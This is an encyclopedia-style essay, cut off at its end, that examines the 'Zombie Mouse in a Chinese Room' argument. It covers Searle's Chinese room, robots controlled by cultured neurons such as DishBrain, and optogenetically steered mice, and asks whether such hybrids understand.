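# The "Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room" argument of Nasuto, Bishop, Roesch and Spencer

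## Searle's Chinese room and what the paper sets out to show

The "Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room" argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether living tissue can supply what a computer program arguably lacks on its own, an understanding of what its symbols mean. It extends the Chinese room argument, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 against the idea that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues (2014), in *Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room*, apply Searle's reasoning to two kinds of laboratory hybrid: robots that run on cultured rat neurons, and live rodents whose movements an experimenter steers by stimulating the brain.

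Nasuto and colleagues argue that if the Chinese room argument holds, it also holds against bio-machine hybrids "as currently engineered" and against cognitive robotics, the branch of AI that gives programs a body with sensors and motors. They say they are not trying to buttress Searle. Someone who thinks Searle was wrong can therefore accept their thesis and still expect robots to understand things one day. The thesis challenges people who accept Searle's argument against ordinary computers but hope that a dish of neurons will escape it. Nasuto and colleagues sometimes go further, though. Early on they write that Searle's argument "refutes" strong claims for AI, and in their closing summary they drop the condition and claim to have demonstrated that neither kind of hybrid understands the world, which would require Searle to be right.

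Slawomir Nasuto, Etienne Roesch and Matthew Spencer worked at the University of Reading, where Nasuto had helped to build one of the neuron-driven robots. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, had co-edited a 2002 volume of essays on the Chinese room. Nasuto and Bishop first presented the argument at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Their chapter in the conference volume, *Of (zombie) mice and animats* (2013), already included the zombie mouse, an imagined animal whose brain an experimenter drives from outside so that it carries out a program. The four-author article appeared online in February 2014 and in print in June 2015. It adds, among other things, a reply to the philosopher John Haugeland, whose objection to Searle is the most serious one the article discusses.

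### The thought experiment

Searle argued against a position he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Strong AI rests on computationalism, the view that the mind is an information-processing system that works by formal computation. "Formal" means that each step depends only on the shapes of the symbols. Those shapes and the rules for handling them are the system's syntax, and the meanings of the symbols are its semantics. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that syntax alone never amounts to semantics.

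Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could print the same answer because it used a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

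Searle then imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those of the first by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, for handing back certain symbols in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Once he is good enough at following the rules and the programmers are good enough at writing them, nobody outside can tell either set of answers from a native speaker's, even though he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese.

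Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do, and the computer has nothing that he lacks. If he can run the program without understanding Chinese, then running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. Searle calls the missing property intentionality, by which a mental state is about something. Beliefs and desires have it, but undirected anxiety does not. For Searle, any intentionality that a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who write its program and interpret its output.

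Searle still accepted that machines can think, since brains, he wrote, are machines and they think. He held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon that depends on the causal powers of the brain, roughly as photosynthesis depends on a certain chemistry. He left it as an empirical question whether some other material could have the same powers.

### Four replies and Searle's answers

Searle had presented the argument to audiences before he published it, and he answered the most common objections in the same paper. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises all of it, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him and he still understands no Chinese,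 so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, but they propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes. He concludes that the extra input is just more syntax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jerry Fodor, one of the architects of computationalism, objected that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may well be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but it does not follow that every link would fail.

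The robot reply matters most for the later debate because it has regained support. Nasuto and Bishop trace this revival to enactivism, a family of views on which cognition arises from a living body acting in its world. Some enactivists emphasize the interaction of movement and perception, which a robot could plausibly have. Others, with whom Nasuto and Bishop agree, emphasize the way living things build and maintain themselves.

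The brain simulator reply replaces scripts with a program that reproduces, synapse by synapse, the firing of neurons in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Denying that the machine understands would then seem to mean denying that the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the machine with a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the rulebook until Chinese answers come out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what they cause. The man's ignorance supports the conclusion much less here than it did in the room, since he is only turning valves, and the argument relies on the intuition that pipes do not understand. Searle seems to have noticed this, because he adds that the man could run the whole network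 in his imagination.

The combination reply brings all of these together in a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull simulating a whole human brain. Searle grants that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to such a robot if we knew nothing more about it. But he argues that once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. He contrasts the robot with apes and dogs, to which we attribute mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

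Nasuto and colleagues set out to explore the possibility left open by that last remark. By Searle's own standards, every machine in the replies he considers is made of the wrong material. That is not obviously true of a robot controlled by living rat neurons, and a live mouse has a complete animal body as well. Nasuto and colleagues count such cases as a fifth line of reply, in which the robot has something like a biological brain.

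### Haugeland's second mind

All of this assumes that Searle's answer to the systems reply works. Haugeland argues that it does not, in the volume that Bishop co-edited. He compares the man who has memorised the rulebook to a patient with multiple personality disorder. One personality is Searle, who speaks English and knows no Chinese. The other, whom Haugeland names Hao, is fluent in written Chinese, knows no English, and is otherwise deaf, dumb, blind and paralysed. Haugeland asks why anyone should conclude that Hao does not understand the Chinese he appears to read and write.

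In his view, Searle equivocates on the word "in". The program is in Searle in the sense that it runs inside his head, but it does not follow that any understanding it produces would be in him in the sense of being his own. Much goes on in people's heads without their knowledge. In Jack Copeland's version of the point, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some part of the brain may solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though the catcher could not solve them. So Searle is not entitled to assume that if Hao understood Chinese, he would too.

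Searle answers the other replies the same way he answers the systems reply. He runs the program himself, looks for understanding in his own mind, and finds none. If he is looking in the wrong mind, all of these answers are in doubt.

In 1980 Searle responded to an earlier version of the Hao idea, the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes how the symbols look to Searle as he handles them, and the dispute is over how they look to Hao. His better reply is to ask what reason there is to believe in the second mind at all. If a program with the right input and output is reason enough, he says, then his stomach might also count as a mind, since it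 too can be described as processing information.

Nasuto and colleagues answer Haugeland with the example of a joke that Searle hears first in Chinese and then in English. In Chinese he may make all the right responses, but he will never get the joke or "feel the laughter". In English he may well find it funny, because he understands the words. They add the case of a small child who laughs along at adults' jokes without really understanding them. An observer cannot tell these cases apart by outward behaviour, and they conclude that the cases differ in kind, in what is there and not merely in what an observer can find out. Searle's English rests on his consciousness of his own body and on his dealings with the world and other people. "Searle-as-Hao", their name for the man when he runs the program, has none of these.

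The example works against anyone who would credit Hao with understanding purely because his answers are correct, since the child's laughter is a fair case of the right behaviour without the understanding. As an answer to Haugeland, however, it comes close to begging the question. "Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room" claims to compare Hao with Searle, but it describes Searle twice, listening in one language and in the other. Haugeland already accepts that Searle feels no amusement at the Chinese joke, and on his picture this is to be expected, because the joke was told to Hao. The comparison does not show whether Hao is amused, and the label "Searle-as-Hao" hides this gap by treating the two as one person in two roles. Closing the gap requires the further premise that nobody can feel anything merely by manipulating uninterpreted symbols. The paper describes Hao's activity in those terms, but a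 computationalist would dispute the description.

The use of jokes raises a smaller difficulty. Someone can get a joke without finding it funny, and a translator can render a pun perfectly without being amused. The paper's case is stronger if the missing experience is that of grasping what the words mean, with laughter as a vivid sign of it.

The same dispute took place a decade before Haugeland's essay, in an exchange among Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that computationalism predicts exactly what Searle reports. If a program gives rise to a mind, it does so at a higher level than the steps themselves, so the person carrying out the steps should expect to notice nothing. Someone could produce brilliant chess by following rules for handling patterns of pixels and never learn that a game was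 going on. To say that there is no second mind is therefore just to deny computationalism, and the room gives no reason to deny it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad replied that Searle argued from plausibility and never offered a proof. Harnad found it wildly implausible that memorising a set of rules should split a person in two, when the usual causes of multiple personality are things like early abuse. He also denied that the rule-following would be chess, since he thought chess needs a player.

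Harnad seems right about how unlikely Hao is, and Perlis seems right about what follows from that. An implausible consequence is some evidence against a theory, but it is not the refutation that Nasuto and colleagues credit Searle with, and it will not persuade those who find the consequence acceptable.

The joke does show how closely Nasuto, Bishop, Roesch and Spencer tie understanding to conscious experience. They follow the philosopher Galen Strawson in holding that the felt difference is central to understanding and thinking. Searle framed his 1980 paper in terms of intentionality and only later stated its conclusion in terms of consciousness as well. The link is open to challenge, since we say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first settling what they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears "what is the sum of 5 and 7" and correctly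 says 12, but whose conscious experience was of being asked for the sum of 10 and 14. If that person understood the question, their understanding did not consist in the conscious experience.

Even if understanding does require experience, Hao fails to understand only if he has no experience, and the article contains no separate proof that computation cannot produce experience. Bishop attempted such a proof elsewhere, arguing that if running a program were enough for consciousness, practically everything would be conscious. He takes this conclusion, known as panpsychism, to discredit the premise.

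In the 2013 chapter, Nasuto and Bishop replace Hao and the joke with a question, having the people outside the room ask in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" They argue that the rulebook can link symbols for outside things to one another, but that nothing in it connects the answer with Searle's own stomach. They add that if his questioners kept the door locked, he would starve while conversing fluently. Haugeland could reply, as he could to the joke, that the question was addressed to Hao. That reply is more awkward for hunger than for amusement, because Hao has no body of his own to feed.

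## Robots controlled by cultured neurons, and the need for a living body

An animat, as Nasuto and colleagues use the word, is a robot controlled by living neurons grown on electrodes. Their example is one that Nasuto helped to build at Reading. *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (Warwick, Xydas and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team made it. They took cortical tissue from rat embryos, separated the cells with enzymes, and grew a culture of about 100,000 neurons in a small glass chamber with an 8x8 grid of electrodes in its floor. Through the electrodes, they could record the firing of nearby cells and stimulate them. The neurons had lost their original connections but began to form new ones within an hour. Electrical signals appeared after about a week and grew into bursts that swept the whole culture. The culture usually stayed active until it was about three months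 old.

The culture stayed in an incubator while the robot, a small wheeled model with sonar, drove around a pen under wireless control. To link the two, the team looked for an existing pathway through the culture. They stimulated a set of electrodes in turn, 16 times each, and searched for a pair in which cells near one electrode (the output) fired within a tenth of a second after a pulse at the other (the input). The cells had to respond this way more than 60% of the time, and no more than 20% of the time to a pulse anywhere else. When the sonar showed a wall less than about 30 cm away, a computer sent a pulse to the input electrode. If the output electrode then registered activity, the computer treated this as a command to turn.

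The output electrode also registered activity when no wall was nearby, and the robot turned then too. Over more than 100 trials, 46 ± 15% of the turns with a live culture followed the detection of a wall. With a simple electronic circuit in place of the culture, the figure was 95 ± 4%. Warwick and colleagues suggested that some of the other turns might be a response to "some thought in the culture", but they also gave the plainer explanation that such cultures fire spontaneously in a way that resembles epilepsy.

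### Why the neurons might make a difference

Nasuto and Bishop's argument does not rely on the robot's poor driving. They note that the Reading cultures had working synapses of kinds found in an intact cortex, including some that use acetylcholine, a chemical messenger linked to attention and memory. The connections were random at first but developed towards the pattern seen in the cortex, with tight local clusters and short paths between distant cells. Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech had also trained an animat to move in a chosen direction by making the stimulation depend on its behaviour. Nasuto and Bishop think this method could in principle teach a culture any association, so they imagine an animat that receives Chinese characters and returns suitable answers.

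Searle's argument does not automatically apply to this animat, because it requires him to do all of the machine's work himself. He could do the interface's part, sending a pulse when the sonar reading fell and turning the wheels when the output electrode registered activity. But he could do the neurons' part by following rules only if he replaced them with a simulation, which would bring back the brain simulator reply. The animat therefore has something he lacks, and anyone who denies that it understands needs a further reason.

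Nasuto and Bishop see two problems with the animat: it has no proper body, and its training is arbitrary relative to the cells' own biology. The second problem would remain even in a complete animal.

### A body or a vat

The premise about the body comes from a 2011 chapter by Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson on the brain in a vat. In this thought experiment, your brain is removed, kept alive in a tank of nutrients, and connected to a supercomputer that sends it exactly the impulses it would receive in your head. Cosmelli and Thompson argued that the tank and computer would have to amount to a surrogate body under the brain's control. By a body they meant a system that regulates itself through its own internal processes and can connect sensing and movement with the outside world. They concluded that consciousness depends on life-regulating processes that closely link neurons with the rest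 of the organism, rather than on neurons alone.

An animat fails this test. The Reading team kept the neurons alive by replacing half of the culture's fluid twice a week and holding the incubator at body temperature, however well or badly the robot steered. The robot's movements changed the sonar readings, which changed the stimulation, which in turn changed the movements, but nothing in this loop helped to keep the neurons alive. Nasuto and colleagues call this "mere sensorimotor coupling". Nasuto's lecture slides, *robots for brains or embodiment versus envatment*, describe the animat as still encased in a "lifeless robotic shell".

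The neurons inside the shell are alive, however, and each maintains itself as a cell. Nasuto and Bishop write that real agents have drives at every level, down to the metabolism of single cells. An animat has the lowest of these levels, but what its cells need has no connection to what the robot does.

The premise is also less well supported than its application. Cosmelli and Thompson wrote about consciousness, and Nasuto and colleagues extend the claim to intentionality by saying that it "might as well apply". That is a natural step for people who tie understanding to experience, but others will want a separate argument. Even if a brain needs something like a body to keep it working, the body may not be part of what understands, just as a computer's power supply is not part of the program it runs.

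### The question about hunger

Nasuto and Bishop argue more directly by asking the man in the room, "Are you hungry?" They regard answering questions about the outside world as a statistical problem that computers can already solve. The man answers questions about hamburgers correctly because the relations among the symbols match the relations among hamburgers, restaurants and bills.

If his questioners ask whether he is hungry, he might follow the rulebook and return a polite "yes". That answer would be true only by luck, since he would return the same symbols after a large meal. The same goes for questions about whether he likes the story or how it makes him feel. Yet he could converse well about whether his questioners were hungry, because their hunger is a fact about the outside world.

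Some roboticists reply that today's robots have too few sensors. Nasuto and Bishop answer that adding a sense of touch or of limb position would only make the rulebook longer. They also ask why linking a movement to a sensation should produce understanding if linking two sensations does not, since both amount to neurons firing together. They argue that if movement does have a special role, the organism's biological makeup, including its metabolism, must explain it. A living thing acts because it has to keep itself alive, whereas nothing inherent in a formal system makes it act.

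But the rulebook fails on hunger only because Nasuto and Bishop stipulate that its entries concern external objects, which computation itself does not require. An engineer could give a robot a battery gauge and a program that reports hunger when the charge is low and sends the robot to recharge. The robot's answer would then depend on its own state, so it would not be right just by luck.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, give a reply that Nasuto and Bishop could use. A phone can signal that its battery is low, and a programmer could make the signals adapt until its owner responded. But if the owner ignores them and charges the phone the next day, it will work just as well, so nothing is at stake for the phone. Fragility alone would not change this, because a soufflé is fragile but does nothing to prevent its own collapse, while an organism works to hold itself together.

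With this reply, the objection to computers becomes that their internal states do not matter to them, rather than that they lack such states. This is a better objection, but it may not rule out machines for good. An engineer could try to build one that would break down irreversibly unless it kept finding energy and repairing itself. Beaulieu and Kriegman even allow that a program unable to move through space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. Having needs is also different from understanding words. An animal's needs explain why food matters to it, but they do not yet explain how the word "hamburger" comes to mean hamburgers, which was Searle's original question.

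### Searle and Warwick on artificial brains

Searle required less than this. Near the end of his 1980 paper, he considers whether a man-made machine could think. He says the answer is obviously yes if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites, because anyone who duplicated the causes would duplicate the effects. Nasuto and colleagues do not discuss this passage.

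Searle could still deny that the Reading robot understood anything, for the simpler reason that a flat layer of 100,000 rat neurons is not sufficiently like a human brain. If someone grew a complete human brain and connected it to a robot, Searle's test would favour the conclusion that it could think. But on the premise about the body, it would still understand nothing as long as technicians and pumps kept the brain alive and the robot's behaviour made no difference to the brain's survival. The claim that Searle's argument extends to animats therefore depends heavily on Cosmelli and Thompson, and a reader can accept everything Searle wrote in 1980 and still reject that claim.

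Kevin Warwick, who led the robot work at Reading, expected much more from it than Nasuto did. Warwick predicts in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* that cultures will grow from a flat layer of 100,000 to 150,000 neurons to about 30 million in three dimensions, and eventually to billions. He expects "thinking robots" before long and asks whether a robot with as many human neurons as a person should have similar rights. He is more careful about the culture he had, writing that when it sent an unexpected command, we can only guess whether it did so intentionally.

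Warwick gives no reason why adding neurons should eventually produce thought. If Searle's test is the right one, though, larger and better organised cultures would at least be progress. In Nasuto's view, they would not fix the main deficiency. He does not rule out another kind of progress, since he concludes in his slides that animats do not escape the Chinese room "(not yet)".

### DishBrain and its successors

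Cultured neurons have since done more than the Reading robot could. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes cultures connected to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. The system, called DishBrain, used about 800,000 cells, according to Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture through the location and rate of their pulses. Activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down.

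A hit produced a short, regular burst of stimulation across all the electrodes. A miss produced four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, after which the ball set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy principle, developed by their co-author Karl Friston. The theory holds that self-organising systems act to make their inputs less surprising. If it is right, a culture should learn to hit the ball simply because misses are followed by noise.

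The team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen in 399 sessions, including controls. Rallies became longer only when neurons received information about the ball, and not in dishes without cells, in cultures that moved the paddle without that information, or in software that moved it at random. The human cultures performed worse than the empty dishes at first but better than all the controls by the end. In a second experiment, the team replaced the feedback with silence or let the ball bounce on after a miss, and only the cultures with the full feedback improved. However, their performance did not rise significantly from one day to the next, so the evidence for learning comes mainly from changes within a session.

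This is still an advance on the Reading robot. Warwick and colleagues chose a pair of electrodes that already gave the response they wanted, whereas Kagan and colleagues fixed the paddle regions beforehand and the cultures had to change their activity to suit them. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, objected that the culture was not really playing Pong, because the researchers could have drawn the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways. This is true and resembles Searle's complaint about computers, since the ball and paddle are there for the people watching, but it does not cast doubt on whether the cultures learned.

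The title's claim of "sentience" was more controversial. Kagan and colleagues defined the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, disputed the claims and reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a deflationary, technical sense. An essay on Philosophy News quotes Kagan as saying of sentience, "we do not mean consciousness", and objects that a blood pressure monitor also responds to sensory impressions. The requirement for adaptive processes probably excludes the monitor, but any robot whose program learns from its sensors would meet it. Sentience in this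 sense is not evidence of the understanding Searle had in mind.

The word "embodied" in the same title bears more directly on the premise about the body. Kagan and colleagues call a culture embodied if it receives feedback about the effects of its own activity. By Cosmelli and Thompson's standard, this is coupling without a body, as in the Reading robot, because a missed ball does not put the culture's survival at risk. But DishBrain is a harder case, because if the free energy principle is correct, the cultures learned through their own tendency to avoid unpredictable input, which the experimenters only exploited. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, on the makers' own assumptions, the design may risk creating artificial suffering. If the culture did suffer, something would be at stake for it even without a body to keep alive.

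Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells the CL1, a box of human neurons on a chip that customers can program directly or through a cloud service. It costs $35,000 and is best known for running Doom (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began operating at the National University of Singapore. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) puts each unit at about 200,000 neurons, or four million in all, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives a total of 16 million. Nexithon Technologies also notes that no published benchmark supports the claim that such machines save energy.

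The tasks have also become harder. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that human brain organoids, millimetre-wide clumps of tissue grown in the laboratory, processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined the organoids. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, describes a system that performs better on learning tasks because it links 15 CL1 units. In all this work, people still decide what the signals stand for. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), a framework for connecting neural cultures to computers, leaves adaptation to the cells but requires a designer to specify each component and its parameters.

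Better results of this kind show that cultured neurons can learn, and they weaken any suspicion that the tissue is too simple or disordered to perform useful tasks. They do not count against the premise about the body, because Nasuto and Bishop had already imagined an animat that answers questions in Chinese and denied that it would understand them. A more relevant experiment would connect the cells' needs to the robot's behaviour by making the culture's supply of nutrients depend on what the robot does. Even then, the researchers would observe only a change in behaviour and would need a further argument to show that it involved understanding.

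Better performance should matter more to Searle, since he relied on both behaviour and material in the case of apes and dogs. On his view, a program's high score at Pong is no evidence of understanding, and Scientific American notes that DeepMind's software mastered the game years ago. Flexible behaviour in a large, well-organised culture of human neurons would meet both of his conditions to some degree, so he would have less reason than Nasuto and Bishop to dismiss it.

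## Rodents steered from outside, and the zombie mouse

A live rat or mouse has the complete body that an animat lacks. It feeds itself, keeps itself warm and repairs its own tissue. Nasuto and Bishop use such animals to show that their other objection to animats, that the training is arbitrary, is enough by itself. If an experimenter made the animal carry out a program and it understood nothing about what it was doing, the lack of a body could not be the reason.

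### Rats that work for a reward

Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, described a way to steer rats with electrical pulses to the brain. In ordinary training, a rat learns to respond to a cue such as a tone because food follows. The team replaced both the tone and the food with pulses. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, they fitted five rats with electrodes and backpacks of electronics. Pulses to the areas that process touch from the whiskers served as cues, and pulses to the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system, served as rewards. The team hoped such rats might one day search collapsed buildings.

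The researchers first trained the rats in a tight figure-eight maze, giving them a reward pulse when they turned correctly. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that the researchers could then guide the animals across open ground and through piles of broken concrete. Nasuto and Bishop note that after several days the rats would turn when cued even without the reward.

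Even continuous stimulation of the reward system could not make one of the rats jump from a dangerous height, and innovations-report quotes Talwar as saying, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts." But the operators could lead the rats into brightly lit open areas, which rats instinctively avoid. The reward seems to have outweighed some fears but not others, as one would expect of an animal with its own preferences.

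Nasuto and Bishop accept this. They write that the method works only if the experimenter treats the rat as a sentient being with desires and goals. They add, more controversially, that the rat must consciously tell the options apart. They therefore concede that the rat might attach its own meanings to the signals. It could come to take a pulse in one whisker area to mean that turning that way will feel good. If an operator used such turns as steps in a program, the rat would have some understanding of the steps, but not of the program.

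The later article is less careful. Nasuto and colleagues describe a rat that "blindly follows motor commands" and count it among the other failures. The experiment does not support that description, but the argument works only if the animal's movements bypass its will.

### A mouse that turns when the light is on

Optogenetics comes closer to this. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, originally from algae or bacteria. Light of the right colour then switches only those neurons on or off, within milliseconds, whereas an electrode stimulates thousands of neighbouring cells of every type.

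Some uses of the technique still rely on reward. In a 2011 experiment by Garret Stuber and colleagues, mice learned to repeat a response because it triggered a flash of light in a pathway between two reward-related brain regions. Nasuto and Bishop cite this work for its precision, but the mice, like the rats, were acting on their own desires.

In an experiment published in 2007, Viviana Gradinaru, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues at Stanford controlled a mouse's movement without training or reward. They ran a fibre-optic cable to its right motor cortex, which controls movement on the left side of the body. Wired's *Algae and Light Help Injured Mice Walk Again* (2009) describes the mouse sniffing around a plastic basin until a student switched on a blue light and it began running in counterclockwise circles. When the light went off, it resumed sniffing. According to The New York Times' *The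 Beam of Light That Flips a Switch That Turns on the Brain* (2007), the scientists said the cable caused no discomfort, although the mouse looked a little confused.

It is well established that stimulating one side of a mouse's motor cortex with an electrode makes the mouse turn the other way. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces*, a 2025 study of five mice, reports that stimulating the right secondary motor cortex of one mouse turned it about 388 degrees to the left.

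### Levers that answer a Chinese story

Nasuto and Bishop extend the Stanford experiment into a thought experiment. Chinese characters reach the mouse's brain as a pattern of neural activity. Light then drives the brain through further patterns until the mouse presses a series of levers, spelling out a correct answer to a question about a story in Chinese. A closed-loop controller monitors the neurons and the behaviour and adjusts the light accordingly. The name "zombie mouse" means only that the mouse's will and conscious perception play no part in the behaviour. The animal may still feel a good deal while its paws move. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had earlier proposed a similar operation on Searle, and Nasuto and Bishop remark that their mouse would fare better than Searle.

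Nobody has built a zombie mouse. The Stanford mouse made one kind of movement in one direction, and a sequence of lever presses would require much finer control. This limitation matters little for a thought experiment if nothing rules out such control in principle.

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The mouse's own needs do not cause the imposed acts. The experimenter causes them, and they create new needs, because moving uses energy.
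2. An animal can come to understand what it is doing only if causation runs the other way, from the needs of its body to its acts.
3. So the mouse does not understand its lever presses, or the story they answer.
4. An animat trained in the same way has the same fault, and less of a body.
5. So the animat does not understand either.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Nasuto and colleagues take from enactivism, the view that only the right type and direction of coupling between body and action leads to understanding. They do not argue for this step independently, so a reader who is not already an enactivist has little reason to accept it. They also describe the light as a constraint that a programmer imposes on the brain, but this point concerns computation in general and does not depend on the mouse.

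### Whether the acts are alien to the mouse

The energy use in the first step does not distinguish imposed acts from voluntary ones, because a mouse that runs to its food also burns energy and becomes hungrier. The difference is that hunger caused the running, while nothing about the Stanford mouse's condition explains its circling. Nasuto and Bishop infer this from how abruptly the circling began and ended, which is reasonable for that mouse.

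It does not hold for every imposed movement. In *Freely Behaving Mice Can Brake and Turn During Optogenetic Stimulation*, a 2021 study, researchers used light to activate cells in a part of the brainstem that controls walking and running. A stronger laser made the mice go faster, but as they approached a corner of the arena they slowed in proportion to their speed on arrival and turned about 90 degrees. The mice were using what they perceived to avoid the walls, even though the experimenters were making them run. A zombie mouse would need a method that excluded this kind of contribution, and whether a method did so could depend on the level of the nervous system at which the light acts.

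In a footnote, Nasuto and colleagues say the mouse is very unlikely to understand imposed behaviour unless that behaviour happens to match exactly what would be natural for it, given all its needs and desires at the time. Suppose the light makes a hungry mouse walk to its food just when it would have gone anyway. The light still causes the movement, and the hunger still plays no part in it. Nasuto and colleagues would therefore have to either drop this exception or accept that the direction of causation is not what matters for understanding.

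One way to keep both would be to make the match reliable. An engineer could build a controller that detected the animal's hunger and walked it to food whenever the hunger rose. The hunger would then cause the walking, by way of the light. This satisfies the second step, but it also means outside control by a formal program is not necessarily a fault.

The second step is also hard to reconcile with ordinary conversation. Searle answers questions about the English story because someone asked, and none of his bodily needs depends on whether the man ate the hamburger. An enactivist could reply, perhaps correctly, that cooperation and curiosity grow out of the needs of a living, social animal. But then the connection between a need and a particular act can be very indirect, and it is harder to explain why the mouse's lever presses could never become connected to its needs. The mouse might, for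 instance, come to expect food after each session and begin to cooperate.

### The alien hand

Nasuto and colleagues compare the steered rodent to a patient with alien hand syndrome, whose arm acts without the patient's will and often against it. Such patients can observe the arm's actions only as a bystander could, and they find no meaning in why it acted. For the animal, the imposed signals might at best resemble drug-induced hallucinations, cut off from any context, and they would stay meaningless even if the animal got used to them.

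The comparison with an alien hand makes it plausible that the mouse would not experience the lever presses as its own, but it is much weaker evidence about understanding. If a patient who reads Chinese watched her alien hand write a Chinese sentence, she would understand every word and still deny that she had written it, because she lacks ownership of the act. Nasuto and colleagues say that the steered animals seem to lose something more than free will and volition, but the alien hand illustrates only the loss of volition. It also has no outside controller. The patient's own living brain moves the arm, so an act can be alien to someone even when it comes from inside her own body.

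The story in Chinese has a simpler problem, which is that no mouse could understand it, whatever made the animal press the levers. Suppose a second mouse learns the same sequence for pieces of cheese. Its hunger drives every press, so causation runs in the direction that enactivists require, but the mouse still has no idea that the sequence has anything to do with a restaurant. The first mouse's failure to understand the story therefore doesn't show what imposed control takes away. The article asks a better question about the Stanford experiment, which is whether the circling mouse understands what it is doing and why. A mouse that turns left of its own accord plausibly has some of this understanding, which the light could remove.

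### The mouse as the man in the room

The zombie mouse takes the place of the man in Searle's room, so defenders of the systems reply can give the same answer they gave Searle, that the whole system might understand even though the mouse does not.

The strength of this answer depends on where the program runs, which Nasuto and Bishop do not make fully clear. If a computer works out the answer and uses the light to move the mouse's paws, the case reduces to an ordinary computer with the mouse as its output device, and the mouse's failure to understand is no surprise. If instead the experimenter has conditioned the mouse's neurons to transform the question into the answer themselves, the case is more interesting because living tissue runs the program. But Haugeland's objection then applies, because the conditioned activity could produce a second mind that understands Chinese even though the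 mouse does not.

Such a second mind may be as implausible in a mouse as in a man, but the mouse provides weaker evidence against it. Searle could at least report what he found when he looked in his own mind, whereas any claim about what the mouse fails to understand has to rest on its behaviour or on a theory. Its behaviour can't support the claim, because the answers are stipulated to be correct, and the theory is the second step of the argument.

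### From the mouse to the animat

Nasuto and Bishop call their last step *a fortiori* because if following a rulebook gives a sentient animal no understanding, it won't give any to a dish of neurons in a robot. This would follow if a richer body could only help understanding, but the mouse's body and mind also make the commands foreign to it. It was exploring a basin for its own reasons when the light interrupted it. Cultured neurons have no such earlier activity to interrupt, and the robot's behaviour is the only behaviour they have ever produced.

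A command imposed on an existing mind may therefore show little about a system built to run that way from the beginning. If a machine forced a person's fingers through a piano piece, the person might learn nothing about the music, but that would not tell us whether a creature whose fingers had always been controlled this way could understand music. Nasuto and Bishop can reply that the training is arbitrary for the cells too, since the cells' metabolism does not depend on which signals they exchange. That is a fair point about animats, but it applies to them directly, so the mouse example adds nothing to it.

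### Who is in charge

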